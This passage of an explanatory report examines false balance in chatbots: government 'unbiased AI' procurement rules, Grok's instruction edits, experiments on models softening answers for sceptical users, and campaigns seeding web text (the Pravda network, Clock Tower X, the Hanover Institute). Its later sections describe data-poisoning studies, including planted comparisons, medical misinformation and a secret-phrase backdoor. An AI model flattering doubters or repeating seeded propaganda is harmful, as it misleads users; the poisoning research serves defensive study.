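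A campaign could also exploit the word "contradictory," because it can produce contradictory information itself. An official who considered the Energy Department's 2025 climate report as reliable as the National Academies' report could cite the truth-seeking principle to demand that a chatbot acknowledge uncertainty.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to write the principles into their purchasing rules. Vought, who directs the White House budget office, also told them to give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. Sellers must provide at least a usage policy, technical documentation, user guides and a channel for complaints. An agency can ask for more, including the results of bias tests and the instructions a model follows when information is contradictory or open to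 interpretation. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller for removing the system.

In May, the Department of Energy (2026) told its buyers to include both principles in all new orders for language models. A department employee could ask a chatbot about hurricanes and report the answer as biased for ignoring the department's own climate report. Vought set no test of evidence for deciding whether such a complaint is right. The Fairness Doctrine had the same weakness.

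The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, first proposed stricter terms. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) describes a draft of 6 March that banned "partisan or ideological judgments" and let the government test models automatically and suspend those that failed. At the time the administration was ordering agencies to stop using Claude, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, as ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) notes. Other developers could see that the government was willing to drop a leading supplier, although that dispute wasn't about balance.

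The GSA softened its terms after more than 75 comments that summer. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", asks only for "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually, and caps what a seller pays for removal at 25 per cent of the order. But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says she doesn't know exactly what that means and worries that officials could label whatever they dislike as ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects the shorter clause to do much less harm, though he thinks an administration with a political agenda could read it broadly.

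The Defense Department has gone further on enforcement. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors will have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that seems to break the rules. A developer could use that time to gather evidence that its model was right, but adding a line about other views would probably be cheaper. Broadcasters had a similar incentive when the cost of a fairness challenge made them drop a subject. None of these documents records a developer changing a scientific answer under pressure, so this is a prediction based on incentives. The order also applies only to what the government buys, and the White House wrote that it should be hesitant to regulate AI models on the private market. But many developers sell versions of one model to all their customers and may not want to maintain a separate one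 for the government.

### Fair and unfair complaints of bias

The order's examples of bias are mostly fair. One AI model drew popes, Vikings and the American founders with the wrong race or sex. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races. A third gave the answer that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's guidelines include nearly the same question, and the approved answer is a plain yes to misgendering the person. A developer can fix all three problems without disputing any scientific finding.

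Unequal treatment is also easy to test. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair approaching a political topic from opposite sides. Anthropic then used a language model to assess whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough. Users have a legitimate complaint if a chatbot writes a persuasive essay for one party's health policy and a weak one for the other's.

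The same test could be harmful if the pairs dealt with questions of fact. A chatbot that argued equally well that vaccines cause autism and that they don't would get a perfect score. Anthropic also scored how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Acknowledging them is helpful in an essay about tax but misleading in an answer about whether lead is toxic. The choice of topics therefore determines whether the test rewards fairness or false balance. Vought mentions pairs of prompts on "politically-oriented topics" as one way to check for bias. Climate change is politically oriented by almost any definition, so an agency could include the causes of global warming in such a test as easily as the merits of a carbon tax.

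State officials have complained too. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers and demanded internal records. He treated the ranking as a simple historical question that the chatbots had got wrong, though he could fairly have objected that no agreed measure exists and that they were presenting a judgement as a finding. People have an incentive to present a judgement as a fact if they expect to win the argument, and to dismiss a fact as a matter of judgement if they expect to lose.

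One way to tell complaints apart is to ask what would satisfy the person complaining. Someone who thinks a chatbot has made a mistake can point to evidence, and someone who thinks it plays favourites can produce two comparable requests that it treated differently. Someone whose only complaint is that a side is missing will be satisfied when the chatbot adds that side, however weak it is. Because developers can treat a scientific question as settled too early, they still need to listen to people who think an answer is mistaken. A chatbot would have been wrong to dismiss Joseph Berkson's objections to the first smoking studies.

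### Grok and its owner

With Grok, much of the pressure came from inside the company. In June 2025 Grok's answer to a user was that right-wing political violence had recently been more frequent and more deadly than left-wing violence. Musk called this false, complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. How often such attacks occur is a factual question, though the answer depends on which attacks researchers count.

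A few weeks later, xAI added the instruction to assume bias in the media, along with one not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It deleted the second instruction within days, after Grok praised Hitler on Musk's social network X. The company blamed a separate set of outdated instructions, so the deleted line may not have been the cause. Still, a developer can evidently change how a chatbot treats disputes by editing a sentence, which is much quicker than retraining the model.

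Reporters and climate scientists who questioned Grok in 2025 also found that some of its answers about the urgency of climate change included contrarian arguments beside the mainstream view. Outsiders couldn't tell whether this came from an instruction, the training or posts it had retrieved. Urgency is partly a value judgement, so discussions of it are a convenient place to introduce doubts about the science.

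### Why a developer might want two sides anyway

Developers also want people to trust and use their products. Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers*, described an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. The paper, *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, compared people with stronger and weaker conspiracy beliefs. The first study had 84 people with stronger beliefs and 93 with weaker ones, and the second, on climate conspiracies, had 23 and 35. Participants used a chatbot called Infobot, which offered eight headlines about the climate, four of them mainstream. Both groups responded positively. Trust and perceived usefulness best predicted whether people wanted to use the chatbot.

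A developer who reads that result could conclude that placing contrarian articles beside mainstream ones wins over doubters without putting off anyone else. That is a commercial reason for false balance, even without a doubt campaign. But people can trust a chatbot and still learn something false from it, so the result doesn't show that the format informs them well. The groups in the climate study were also very small.

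Mohseni and colleagues expected balance to help people who otherwise hear only one side. Someone who never reads mainstream climate news might read some of it if a trusted chatbot offered it alongside the articles they already like. But someone with no view yet could take four articles on each side to mean that the debate is evenly split.

### When the user is the sceptic

Users themselves can press a chatbot for a second side by telling it that they doubt the science. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, adjusting their answers towards what the user seems to want to hear. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether this tendency leads them into false balance on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution.

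The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, three small models that anyone can download. Some prompts asked about an established fact, such as whether people have caused most of the warming since 1950. Others stated a common myth as the user's own opinion. Cheon kept the question the same and varied what the user added to it: nothing, concern about the issue, mild doubt or strong doubt. Cheon reports a total of 135,000 responses, but the paper's breakdown of three models, three subjects and 22,500 conditions multiplies to 202,500.

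An automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 3 for false balance and for faithfulness to the consensus. The scores were close to perfect however doubtful the user was. Cheon then used a finer measure, counting phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged, or set up a false balance. On climate change, strong doubt nearly tripled the rate of assertive phrases in Llama's answers, from 0.066 to 0.185, while hedging and false balance hardly changed. A second judge compared pairs of Llama's answers and rated the reply to the doubter more assertive in 63.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Qwen softened its tone a little but kept its position, and Mistral's answers changed little.

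When a doubtful user repeated a climate myth, Llama used more assertive phrases in its rebuttal (a rise of 0.133), but it used fewer when the myth was about vaccines (a fall of 0.050). Qwen showed no such reversal. Using fewer assertive phrases is very different from agreeing with the myth, but a parent who already doubts vaccines is the person who most needs a clear rebuttal.

Cheon also tried conversations about climate change in which the user grew more sceptical over five turns and ended with talk of a conspiracy. The two tests in the table use different scales, so only the direction of change is comparable between columns.

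| Model | Assertive phrases, one question with strong doubt | Assertiveness score, first to fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | +0.119 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | +0.054 | −0.22 |
| Mistral | +0.002 | +0.17 |

Llama's overall decline was small because its statements of established fact weakened by 0.38 while its corrections of myths strengthened by 0.50. A persistent doubter would therefore do better to keep questioning a fact, roughly as the tobacco industry did, than to assert a falsehood. But Cheon tested only a modest number of items this way and offers the result as a demonstration, not a precise measurement.

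The title of the paper refers to Mistral. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell, from a model's internal activity, whether a prompt was neutral or strongly sceptical. Their accuracy was 100 per cent for Llama and Qwen but only 72 per cent for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral's answers to single questions stayed stable because the model barely detected the doubt. That may be right, but the sceptical prompts also contained extra words, and the classifiers could have been detecting those. Cheon also inserted Llama's internal state from a neutral prompt into its processing of a sceptical one, but the results were inconclusive.

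All three models have only seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Cheon leaves larger and closed models to future research. Developers may have trained those models more thoroughly to resist pressure, or to please users. The experiment also varied the user's beliefs but not the developer's rules. A model that doesn't give in to a user's doubts could still present two sides to everyone if its developer had classed the question as controversial.

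Researchers have done some testing of commercial chatbots, though mostly of older versions. FitzGerald, of Queensland University of Technology, and her colleagues posed as "casually curious" users and asked ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini Flash 1.5, Grok-2 Mini and several other chatbots about nine conspiracy theories. How firmly the chatbots pushed back depended on both the chatbot and the theory. They seemed to have stronger safeguards on racism and on national traumas such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Developers have since replaced these models, and a curious question puts much less pressure on a chatbot than five rounds of growing doubt. Still, the results suggest that a chatbot's response to one false claim is a poor guide to its response to another.

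## Text published to reach chatbots: the Pravda network and paid campaigns

A campaign that can't change a chatbot developer's rules can still publish seeded text, which is text meant for AI systems to train on or retrieve. Some researchers call large-scale seeding "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). The best-documented cases come from governments and mostly concern wars. A company could use the same methods to obscure an unwelcome scientific finding, and at least one advertising firm already sells them to ordinary brands.

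### Training text and retrieval

Suppose the company that made a town's water pipes publishes 500 web pages disputing the lead measurements. For the pages to affect a chatbot through training, a crawler (a program that copies web pages automatically) has to find them, and they have to pass the developer's filters for duplicates and poor-quality text. The developer then has to train and test a new model, which can take many months. According to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), only a full retraining can then remove the harmful text's influence. That claim may be too strong, since developers can also tune a model to reject particular claims, but they would first have to notice the problem.

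Published text can affect a chatbot's answers within hours through retrieval, in which the chatbot looks up pages while it answers. The developer can also reverse this effect more easily, by blocking the company's sites.

Retrieval and training require different tests. If a chatbot cites one of the company's pages, it has retrieved that page, but a tester would have to ask again with the page blocked to show that it changed the answer. Testing the training route would require switching off web access and using a model trained after the pages appeared, ideally alongside one trained without them. A false claim with no citation could have come from either route, or the model could have generated it without drawing on the pages at all. Most audits use ordinary chatbots with web access, so they provide more evidence about retrieval than about training.

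### The Pravda network

The largest known example is Pravda (Russian for "truth"), a group of websites unconnected with the older news site Pravda.ru. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reports that the network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and grew to about 150 sites covering 49 countries in dozens of languages. About 40 of the sites are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. The network only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In 2024 it put out about 3.6 million articles, or nearly 10,000 a day.

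In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, described the sites as largely identical automated pages. In *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), it concluded only that the network "appears to be set up" to flood language models. A week later NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, presented this as confirmed. In its report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) wrote that the network aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. They cited a speech in which John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who became a propagandist in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

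Dougan's speech shows that a Russian propagandist had the idea, but not that the network's owners built it for that purpose. They started it seven months before ChatGPT came out, so chatbots can hardly have been the original target, although the aim may have changed. Publishing the same stories on many sites is also an old way to climb search rankings. Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, as Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. A contractor who had to show results to an official would want to report millions of articles whether or not any person or chatbot read them.

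### Two audits that disagree

Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5 per cent of answers, debunked them in 48.2 per cent and were inconclusive in 18.2 per cent.

Alyukov and colleagues repeated the exercise on 22 April 2025 with ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Of their 13 questions, five came from NewsGuard, three dealt with broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five closely followed specific Pravda stories. They asked each chatbot each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

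Only 21 of those answers, or 5 per cent, supported the false claim, and Gemini produced about two-thirds of them. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers, or 8 per cent, nearly all from Copilot. Of these answers, 14 were to NewsGuard's questions, 20 were to the very specific ones, and none were to questions about the widely debunked claims.

The researchers blame data voids, which are questions on which so few reliable pages exist that unreliable ones dominate the search results. NewsGuard's *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes one. In January 2025 Russian state media claimed that a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. The Danish military had no such instructor. Before the story spread, the name had referred online to an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America, so anyone who searched for the pilot would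 find mostly the false reports. Several chatbots repeated them as fact. By contrast, when NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, which journalists had covered in detail, every chatbot except China's DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity.

Alyukov and colleagues treat data voids as an alternative to grooming. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. I doubt the two explanations are so easy to separate. A network that republishes 10,000 articles a day will fill some data voids without aiming at them, and a user who asks about Jepp Hansen gets the same wrong answer whether or not the network targeted that void. Citations are also evidence about retrieval, so their pattern can't rule out an effect on training. The low rate of false answers is better evidence against a large effect through either retrieval or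 training, though the team asked only thirteen different questions, however many times it repeated them.

### Russian claims as the other side

A campaign that aims to create doubt may succeed if a chatbot merely treats its claim as one side of a dispute. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, only four used them to support the false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to a known disinformation campaign. But about a third presented the Pravda sites as part of "conflicting reports". The audit's 5 per cent leaves out answers that reported a conflict without confirming the false claim. Alyukov and colleagues still saw a problem with such answers, because listing Pravda sites without a warning may make them look legitimate.

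A more detailed earlier study, *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024), put 28 questions about the war in Ukraine to Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat in October 2023, four times each. It recorded whether each answer gave the Russian version of events and, if so, whether it also told the reader that this version was false or propagandistic. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

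| Chatbot | Answers giving the Russian view | Share of those without a rebuttal | Unrebutted, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | 47% | 7.5% | about 4% |
| Bing Chat | 24% | 35% | about 8% |
| Perplexity | 36% | 40% | about 14% |

Makhortykh and colleagues compare answers that mentioned the Russian view without rebutting it to false balance in journalism. Bard mentioned that view most often but nearly always rebutted it, so counting mentions alone would have made the most careful of the three chatbots look the worst.

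Perplexity rarely took the Russian view from Russian sources. Outlets directly affiliated with the Kremlin, such as the news agency TASS, made up less than 1 per cent of its references, while Western news media and non-governmental organisations made up around 60 per cent. The researchers suggest that reputable outlets had often reported the Kremlin's claims to refute them, and the chatbot had copied the claims without the refutations, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a government wouldn't need to publish pages for chatbots. It could issue a denial, and reporters who follow the practice Gaye Tuchman described would print it as something the government had said.

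The answers also varied from one attempt to the next, because chatbots generate text partly at random. When two testers asked Bing Chat the same questions, the accuracy of its answers differed for 53 per cent of the questions. When the testers asked Bard whether Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas region, one response was no and another described it as a realistic possibility. A single test is therefore poor evidence of how a chatbot will answer the next person.

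### The test of July 2026

In mid-July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six newer chatbots with web access, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes the test, which used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The testers asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true.

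On average the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery that June, for instance, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots replied that it hadn't.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. A search failed if the only relevant links on its first page uncritically repeated the false story, and a chatbot failed if it never challenged the story. The chatbots failed less often. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine may therefore protect people from some propaganda, but reading only the AI summaries may expose them to more.

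Some answers presented a false story first and the doubt about it much later. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published it; a network of pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunking, and many readers would have stopped before reaching it.

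### Why the rates differ

The four audits seem to disagree wildly, but they counted different things.

| Date | Chatbots | What the headline rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 3 | Answers that differed, wholly or partly, from the experts' | 27–44%, depending on the chatbot |
| March 2025 (published) | 10 | Answers that repeated the false claim | 33.5% |
| April 2025 | 4 | Answers that supported the false claim | 5% |
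| July 2026 | 6 | Answers that fell short of a full debunking | about 25% |

NPR counted muddled answers as failures. By that standard, NewsGuard's failure rate in March 2025 would have been about 52 per cent, because it would have included inconclusive answers as well as false ones. The apparent large improvement by July 2026 may well reflect better chatbots, but the stories and the selection of chatbots had also changed.

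The 2023 rates partly reflect real uncertainty about the facts. One question was how many Russian soldiers had died. The experts accepted any figure from 120,000 to 240,000, and the chatbots gave figures from 34,000 to 300,000. There was no agreed number, though some of the chatbots' figures were badly wrong.

Only the two audits from spring 2025 measured nearly the same thing, yet NewsGuard's rate is more than six times the academic audit's. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard's questions were obscure and designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and that NewsGuard released neither the full set nor its rules for sorting answers. They also accuse it of mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's published results do have a separate category for debunked claims, so any mixing must have happened when it sorted the answers,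 which outsiders can't check. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI developers FAILSafe, a product that supplies data for blocking false claims. However, the academic audit covered only four chatbots, all from large companies, while NewsGuard's ten included smaller services such as You.com, and a few very bad chatbots could have raised NewsGuard's average.

These rates don't measure how often ordinary users encounter propaganda, because the testers asked only about stories they already knew to be false. Google told NPR that such questions are rare. They probably are rare among all the questions people ask, but someone who has just seen a video about Ukrainian soldiers in France is likely to ask about it.

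Developers also react to audits. Microsoft's search engine stopped producing summaries for the failed questions that NPR had sent the company, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. A researcher who repeated NPR's questions now would probably get better results even if the chatbots handled new false stories no better than before. The Pravda network only republishes stories from other sources, so blocking its sites leaves those stories available elsewhere. When NewsGuard checked again in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but were still repeating Russian claims from other unreliable sources.

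### Traces in training text

DFRLab looked for Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training text. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny fraction of the roughly two billion items in each monthly release, but it could be a large share of the pages on a subject that few others write about.

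Developers filter the archive before training on it, so an article in the archive may not end up in a model's training text. DFRLab therefore tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that Meta released without the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. The researchers entered the first sentence of an article and let the model continue. If it reproduced the rest nearly word for word, it had almost certainly trained on the article. The model's training text ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so the researchers could not properly test the network's own text this way and used older propaganda instead.

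One article passed the test, a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine that the Russian state broadcaster RT published in January 2023. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year, and the model completed it almost verbatim. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to a Russian operation called Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed them, or a model may be more likely to memorise one article that appears many times in its training data than thousands that each appear once.

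Chance also mattered. A network of Chinese public relations firms known as Glassbridge built pages that use a script to load their text after opening. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it archived empty pages. The network's press releases were on plainer pages, and the model could recite one that announced a Chinese television documentary about the Iraq War.

DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data and that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew" future answers, but the tests support a weaker claim. A model can reproduce an article from its first sentence and still answer that the story is false when asked about it. DFRLab reports no test of how the model answers questions about the laboratories. The RT result shows that propaganda can survive filtering and leave a trace in a large model, which is a necessary step towards changing its answers.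 Researchers can measure the later steps by planting text in a model's training data themselves.

### Clock Tower X

The Pravda network's operators haven't published their plans, but American law has made a similar campaign unusually visible. Anyone in the United States who does political or publicity work for a foreign government must register with the Justice Department and file their contracts. Clock Tower X registered as an agent of Israel on 18 September 2025. The firm is led by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign for part of the race. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) reported that the first contract was worth $6 million and ran until the end of the year. The French advertising group Havas was the go-between.

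In the contract, Clock Tower X promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The Quincy Institute's *The Eighth Front*, a critical study of Israel's publicity spending, puts the firm's total at $46.5 million over a year and lists eleven websites. One presents Israel as committed to peace, and another argues that its military actions in Gaza follow international law. Clock Tower X has also worked on social media videos and a mass texting campaign, so the $46.5 million did not all go toward influencing chatbots.

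Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) explains the method. Market Brew, a company that Parscale's firm invests in, built an imitation AI platform and tested which pages it picked up. Pages with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure did best. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, denies that anyone can persuade an AI system directly and says his company only makes its clients' facts "eligible" to appear in an answer.

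The campaign's aim is on record, but its effect is much harder to establish. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using information from the sites, but the team declined to publish any data. When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas, using language from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them. But Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) says the campaign is working, according to disinformation experts who reviewed its analysis of chatbot queries and training data. It also reports that most of the sites get only a few hundred visitors a month, which is as consistent with unsuccessful websites as with sites meant for machines.

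Showing that the campaign had an effect would require comparing many chatbot answers with and without the sites, and neither Parscale's team nor Axios has published such a comparison. Answers vary too much for one search by Axios to show that the campaign failed. A citation wouldn't show that it succeeded either, because the client gains very little if a chatbot cites a Clock Tower X page for, say, the date of a treaty.

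The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* notes that each site carries a statement disclosing that Clock Tower X runs it on behalf of the State of Israel. Visitors can find this statement, but a chatbot summarising an article from one of the sites may leave it out.

### The Hanover Institute

A second contractor for Israel, the advertising firm Piro, created the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which more closely resembles the think tanks that disputed climate science. According to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, the institute's website published more than 100 unsigned reports within a month of its launch in summer 2026. A detection tool classified three of them as entirely AI-written, though such tools can be wrong. Each headline is a question that people might type into a chatbot, and the site has a file that makes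 its contents easier for language models to read. Like the Clock Tower X sites, it discloses who distributes its reports.

Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, says the firm's job was to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record and counter misinformation about Israel, according to Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*. Alice Lee of NewsGuard told Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, that language models favour concrete statistics and strong citations, which all the articles have. Good research has both too, so a developer can't use them to tell seeded text from ordinary scholarship.

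Reports conflict about Hanover's success. CTech, an Israeli technology site, says a Politico investigation found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing Hanover's articles. Novara attributes those tests to Piro, which would have wanted a positive result. When Novara put similar questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, none used Hanover as a source.

One of the subjects is bias in chatbots. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) says that tests have found measurable bias against racial, ethnic and religious groups in leading chatbots. Researchers have good reasons to study such bias, but a client that publishes both complaints about chatbots and articles for chatbots to retrieve can try to influence both the developer and the chatbots' answers.

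Hanover's article on food supplies in Gaza shows how seeded text could make an agreed conclusion look disputed. The unnamed writer, or program, concedes that there is a real consensus behind the accusation against Israel, but then points out that it consists of six documents from five bodies and calls this "a count of assertions". On this view, a seventh organisation reaching the same conclusion would add no new kind of evidence, because each body had gathered material and applied its own threshold.

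This argument is partly right, since five organisations that rely on the same figures provide less support than the number suggests. But it applies only if the organisations did share their evidence, and nobody can learn that by counting documents. Someone could also describe twenty-nine laboratory reports of lead in a town's water as "a count of assertions", since each laboratory gathered samples and applied its own threshold. A chatbot that repeated the phrase without describing the evidence would make a strong consensus and a weak one sound alike.

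### Seeding a scientific dispute

Hanover's article still differs considerably from the tobacco industry's campaign. Measurement can show whether people in Gaza lack food, but whether a government has a policy of starving them also depends on intent and law. Nearly all the other seeded claims concern events, such as who bombed a monastery or whether a Danish pilot existed. None of the four audits asked about a settled scientific finding, and none of the studies of Clock Tower X and Hanover shows that a campaign made chatbots present one as disputed. The closest evidence in these audits and studies is a handful of answers in which Copilot and other chatbots treated Pravda stories as conflicting reports.

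A bad answer alone would not prove such a case. Chatbots are already trained on plenty of genuine contrarian writing about climate change and vaccines, so a two-sided answer could come from that or from the developer's own rule about controversial subjects. A tester would need a record of the chatbot's answers from before the campaign, and would have to show that the second side appeared afterwards and disappeared when the chatbot could no longer reach the seeded pages.

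If the data-void explanation is right, famous scientific questions are poor targets. There are so many reliable pages about smoking or global warming that even thousands of a campaign's pages might hardly show up in a search. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A new chemical with three published studies would be a much better target, as would one town's tap water if the lab results were in files that search engines rarely find.

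Companies can already buy help of this kind. Piro sells brands a service called "AI Story Optimization", which Rosenberg describes as finding where a brand's narrative is "thin, inconsistent, or missing" and then strengthening the signals that shape how AI explains it. He was writing about shoppers who ask a chatbot what to buy, but the same method would also help a manufacturer whose product had just come under suspicion. The manufacturer could find the gaps and fill them before the first independent study came out.

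## Experiments that plant false or fringe text in AI systems

A tester who gets a two-sided answer from a chatbot usually can't tell where the second side came from. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting text themselves. They train two copies of a model on the same material, add the planted passages to the training material of only one, and compare the answers. Many of them call this "poisoning" and say it changes what a model "believes", mostly meaning how it answers.

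### Reaching the training text

Planted text can't affect a model's training unless a developer collects and keeps it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely this is for comments under web pages. They scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, replaced readers' comments with their own text, and applied the filters used to build Dolma 3, an openly published collection of training text. They posted nothing on real websites.

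They found comments on 3.4 per cent of the pages. The software that extracts plain text kept the planted comment 71.9 per cent of the time, and 5.5 per cent of the pages that still contained it passed every filter. For a page chosen at random, the chance of success is therefore:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is only about one page in 750, but somebody who could comment on all of them would reach about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. The estimate doesn't account for moderators, who would delete some of the comments.

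Planted advertisements were less effective because the crawler doesn't save their text. Graf and colleagues also tested having a language model rewrite web pages before they were used for training. Rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Opinions that sound ordinary may therefore be harder to remove than obvious attacks.

### False comparisons that survive tuning

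Later tuning might undo the effect of planted text on a model. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes from scratch, the largest with 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In one experiment, 0.1 per cent of the tokens came from planted conversations in which an assistant compared two things and always favoured the same one. Half of the 100 comparisons were between competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and half were factual questions that the assistant always answered wrongly, for instance by saying that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest.

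Zhang and colleagues then tuned the models on ordinary sample answers and preference ratings. The tuned models still leaned towards the planted side on questions that were not in their training data. The largest model wrote that Texas was slightly smaller than California.

This experiment is closer to a doubt campaign than most poisoning experiments are, because the planted text affected anyone who asked about the subject. But 0.1 per cent is a lot of text. It was 100 million tokens here, and would be a billion in a training set of a trillion tokens. The researchers also tried much smaller shares, but not with the comparisons. A share of 0.001 per cent was enough for one of their other attacks, which made models produce gibberish after a secret phrase.

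Graf and colleagues planted preferences between three pairs of companies, including Pfizer and Moderna, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The planted preferences clearly shifted the models' answers. After tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 per cent. If that trend continued, tuning would remove most of the effect from a large commercial model. It may not continue, however, because Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern with model size in their comparisons.

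A model's preferences between companies are also easy to change. There is no scientific consensus on whether Citroën makes better cars than Renault, so the model has little to unlearn.

### Medical falsehoods

Alber and colleagues planted claims that could hurt patients. They simulated an attack on a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US health agency's summary of their paper in *Nature Medicine*. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they used about 2,000 articles to replace one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8 per cent. They replaced 0.001 per cent of the tokens, a hundredth of the share Zhang and colleagues used for their comparisons.

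*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that the rise was in answers to adversarial prompts. It therefore doesn't measure how often a patient with an ordinary question would get a harmful reply. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning. TechSpot reports that the models also produced more harmful answers on medical subjects that the planted articles hadn't covered.

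Alber's team also built software that checks a model's answers against a stored network of medical relationships. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the researchers work, says the software caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. About a fifth of its warnings were false alarms. Such software suits claims with a definite error, like the claim that a drug treats a disease it doesn't treat. It might find nothing to check in an answer that merely called a vaccine's safety "debated".

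### What 250 documents can do

Alber's team calculated that an attacker would need 40,000 articles to poison a model trained on 2 trillion tokens. This assumes that the amount of planted text must grow with the amount of training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption on a different kind of attack and found that it did not hold.

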